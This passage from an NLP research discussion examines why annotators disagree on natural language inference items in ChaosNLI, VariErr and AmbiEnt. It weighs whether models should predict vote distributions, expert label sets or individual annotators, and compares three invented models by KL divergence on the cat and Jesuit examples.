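Other researchers have tried to explain disagreement by properties of the items. Choi grouped the hypotheses in ChaosNLI by logical words such as *no* and *most*, and this grouping explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in the entropy of the votes. Adding counts of other logical features raised this to 5.0% on unseen items. A classifier with all the features ranked a high-entropy item above a low-entropy one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

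The kind of disagreement didn't differ much either. Among items that are also in VariErr and had more than one label, annotators later rejected at least one label on 40% of those with such words and 33% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Logical complexity is evidently a minor cause of disagreement, at least on items chosen for low agreement.

Missing information is a more plausible cause. If so, replacing a caption with the photo it describes should reduce disagreement. Yet when Riedler and colleagues had the same people judge both, the average entropy hardly changed, although many individual items did. Disagreement fell on 63 of the 225 items and rose on 85. On another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but involved different labels. For example, a photo can show whether a woman is smiling but raise a new question about whether her smile means she is happy.

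The study has no comparison in which people judge the same caption twice, so some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers also compared each person's two explanations on those 170 items, 850 pairs in all. In 157 pairs, the person kept the label but changed the reason, which a count of labels would miss.

Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, the average was 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items that split three to two. Annotators who disagree are a little less sure but still fairly confident, which fits differences in interpretation or threshold better than shared doubt.

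### Should a model match the votes?

The first argument for predicting the votes is that they are reproducible. A second hundred annotators vote almost like the first, so the distribution is a stable fact about readers, whatever causes it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue on similar grounds that researchers should evaluate models against the full range of judgements. The vote shares also carry information that a list of possible labels leaves out. Someone about to write "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" would want to know that most readers will take it as worry. Predicting the votes also requires no theory of disagreement, which is an advantage because, as Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge, there is no established way to separate ambiguity from the other causes.

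Jayaweera and Dorr nevertheless want NLI systems to first detect an ambiguity, then classify it, write out the readings and only then predict a label for each. They argue that ambiguity in the text is the most common and most reliable sign of real differences in interpretation. However, they count probable inferences, such as the one from Sir James's nod, as ambiguity. Without those, the first class in Jiang and de Marneffe's taxonomy would shrink from 347 category assignments to 182, but it would still be the largest, ahead of gaps in the instructions with 102.

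Liu, Wu and colleagues likewise argue that when the uncertainty is in the input, a model should identify the reasons for it rather than reproduce the spread of answers. Jiang and de Marneffe add that a fact-checking system must eventually decide whether a statement is false, and that "entailment or contradiction, depending on the reading" is easier to act on than a set of percentages.

Experiments have not settled which target works better. Jiang and de Marneffe trained one classifier on four classes (the three labels and "complicated") and another on vote distributions, then converted the second one's predictions into classes to compare them. The four-class classifier was better at finding complicated items, with an F1 score of 62.3 against 48.8. But they left out the 706 of 1,599 ChaosNLI MNLI items whose leading label had between 60 and 80 votes. These items fit a category least well,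 and a distribution can represent them without difficulty.

On AmbiEnt, a classifier that chose among the seven possible label sets predicted the exact set for 43.6% of the pairs. A classifier trained on label distributions with Zhou and colleagues' distillation method reached 24.3%, and one trained on MNLI and ChaosNLI to predict several labels reached 15.8%. The training data seem to matter more than the form of the prediction, since the best classifier was trained on WANLI, the dataset from which AmbiEnt's generated pairs were derived.

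A third proposal is to predict each annotator's label, which was a task in LeWiDi-2025. This approach can represent strict and lenient readers separately, but it requires annotator identities, which the ChaosNLI data don't include.

### Two readings and a careless label

The cat and Jesuit items show where these proposals differ. In the cat item, 22% of the votes went to a second reading. In the Jesuit item, one of the five first-round labels (20%) was a mistake. An evaluator who sees only the vote shares can't tell the second reading from the mistake, and a rule that accepts every label with at least 20% of the votes accepts both.

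The table shows the KL divergence from the votes for three invented models. The vote-matching model gives each label 99% of its share of the votes and the unused label 0.01, and it doesn't change its answer when someone rewrites the sentence. The confident model always gives 0.98 to the leading label of the original item. The reading model spreads its probability over the two readings of the original cat sentence but gives 0.98 to the correct label for each rewriting and for the Jesuit item.

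| | Cat, original sentence | Cat, mean of the two rewritings | Jesuits, all first-round labels | Jesuits, after removing the rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-matching model | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.010 | 0.233 |
| Confident model | 0.509 | 2.313 | 0.437 | 0.020 |
| Reading model | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.437 | 0.020 |

When scored against the raw votes, the vote-matching model is the best of the three because it also predicts the slip. It does poorly on the rewritings because it remains unsure about sentences that all nine workers understood the same way. Rejecting the slip reverses the ranking on the Jesuit item. The confident model does well there because it never allows for a second answer, which is also why it fails on the cat item. With a hundred voters, one person's slip would hurt the reading model's score much less, but more votes would not remove a mistake that many people make,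 like the one about the townsfolk.

Label sets chosen by experts give the right target for both items, {neutral, contradiction} for the cat and {contradiction} for the Jesuits. They cost more than votes, and experts disagree too. On a sample of 50 AmbiEnt pairs, the four researchers who checked the dataset reached a kappa of only 0.44 on whether neutral belonged in the set. Predicting individual annotators helps least here. The person who made the slip had also chosen the right label, so nobody would have predicted the slip from their habits, and nobody knows whether the two workers who took "I'm afraid" as bad news would favour that reading elsewhere.

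The label set does worse on the Sir James item, which has neither a second reading nor an obvious error. The set {entailment, neutral} would be the same whether 63 or 93 people had taken the nod as agreement. Rewriting the item doesn't help, because any sentence that settled the matter would add a fact the story leaves out. The vote shares are the better target for items like this one.
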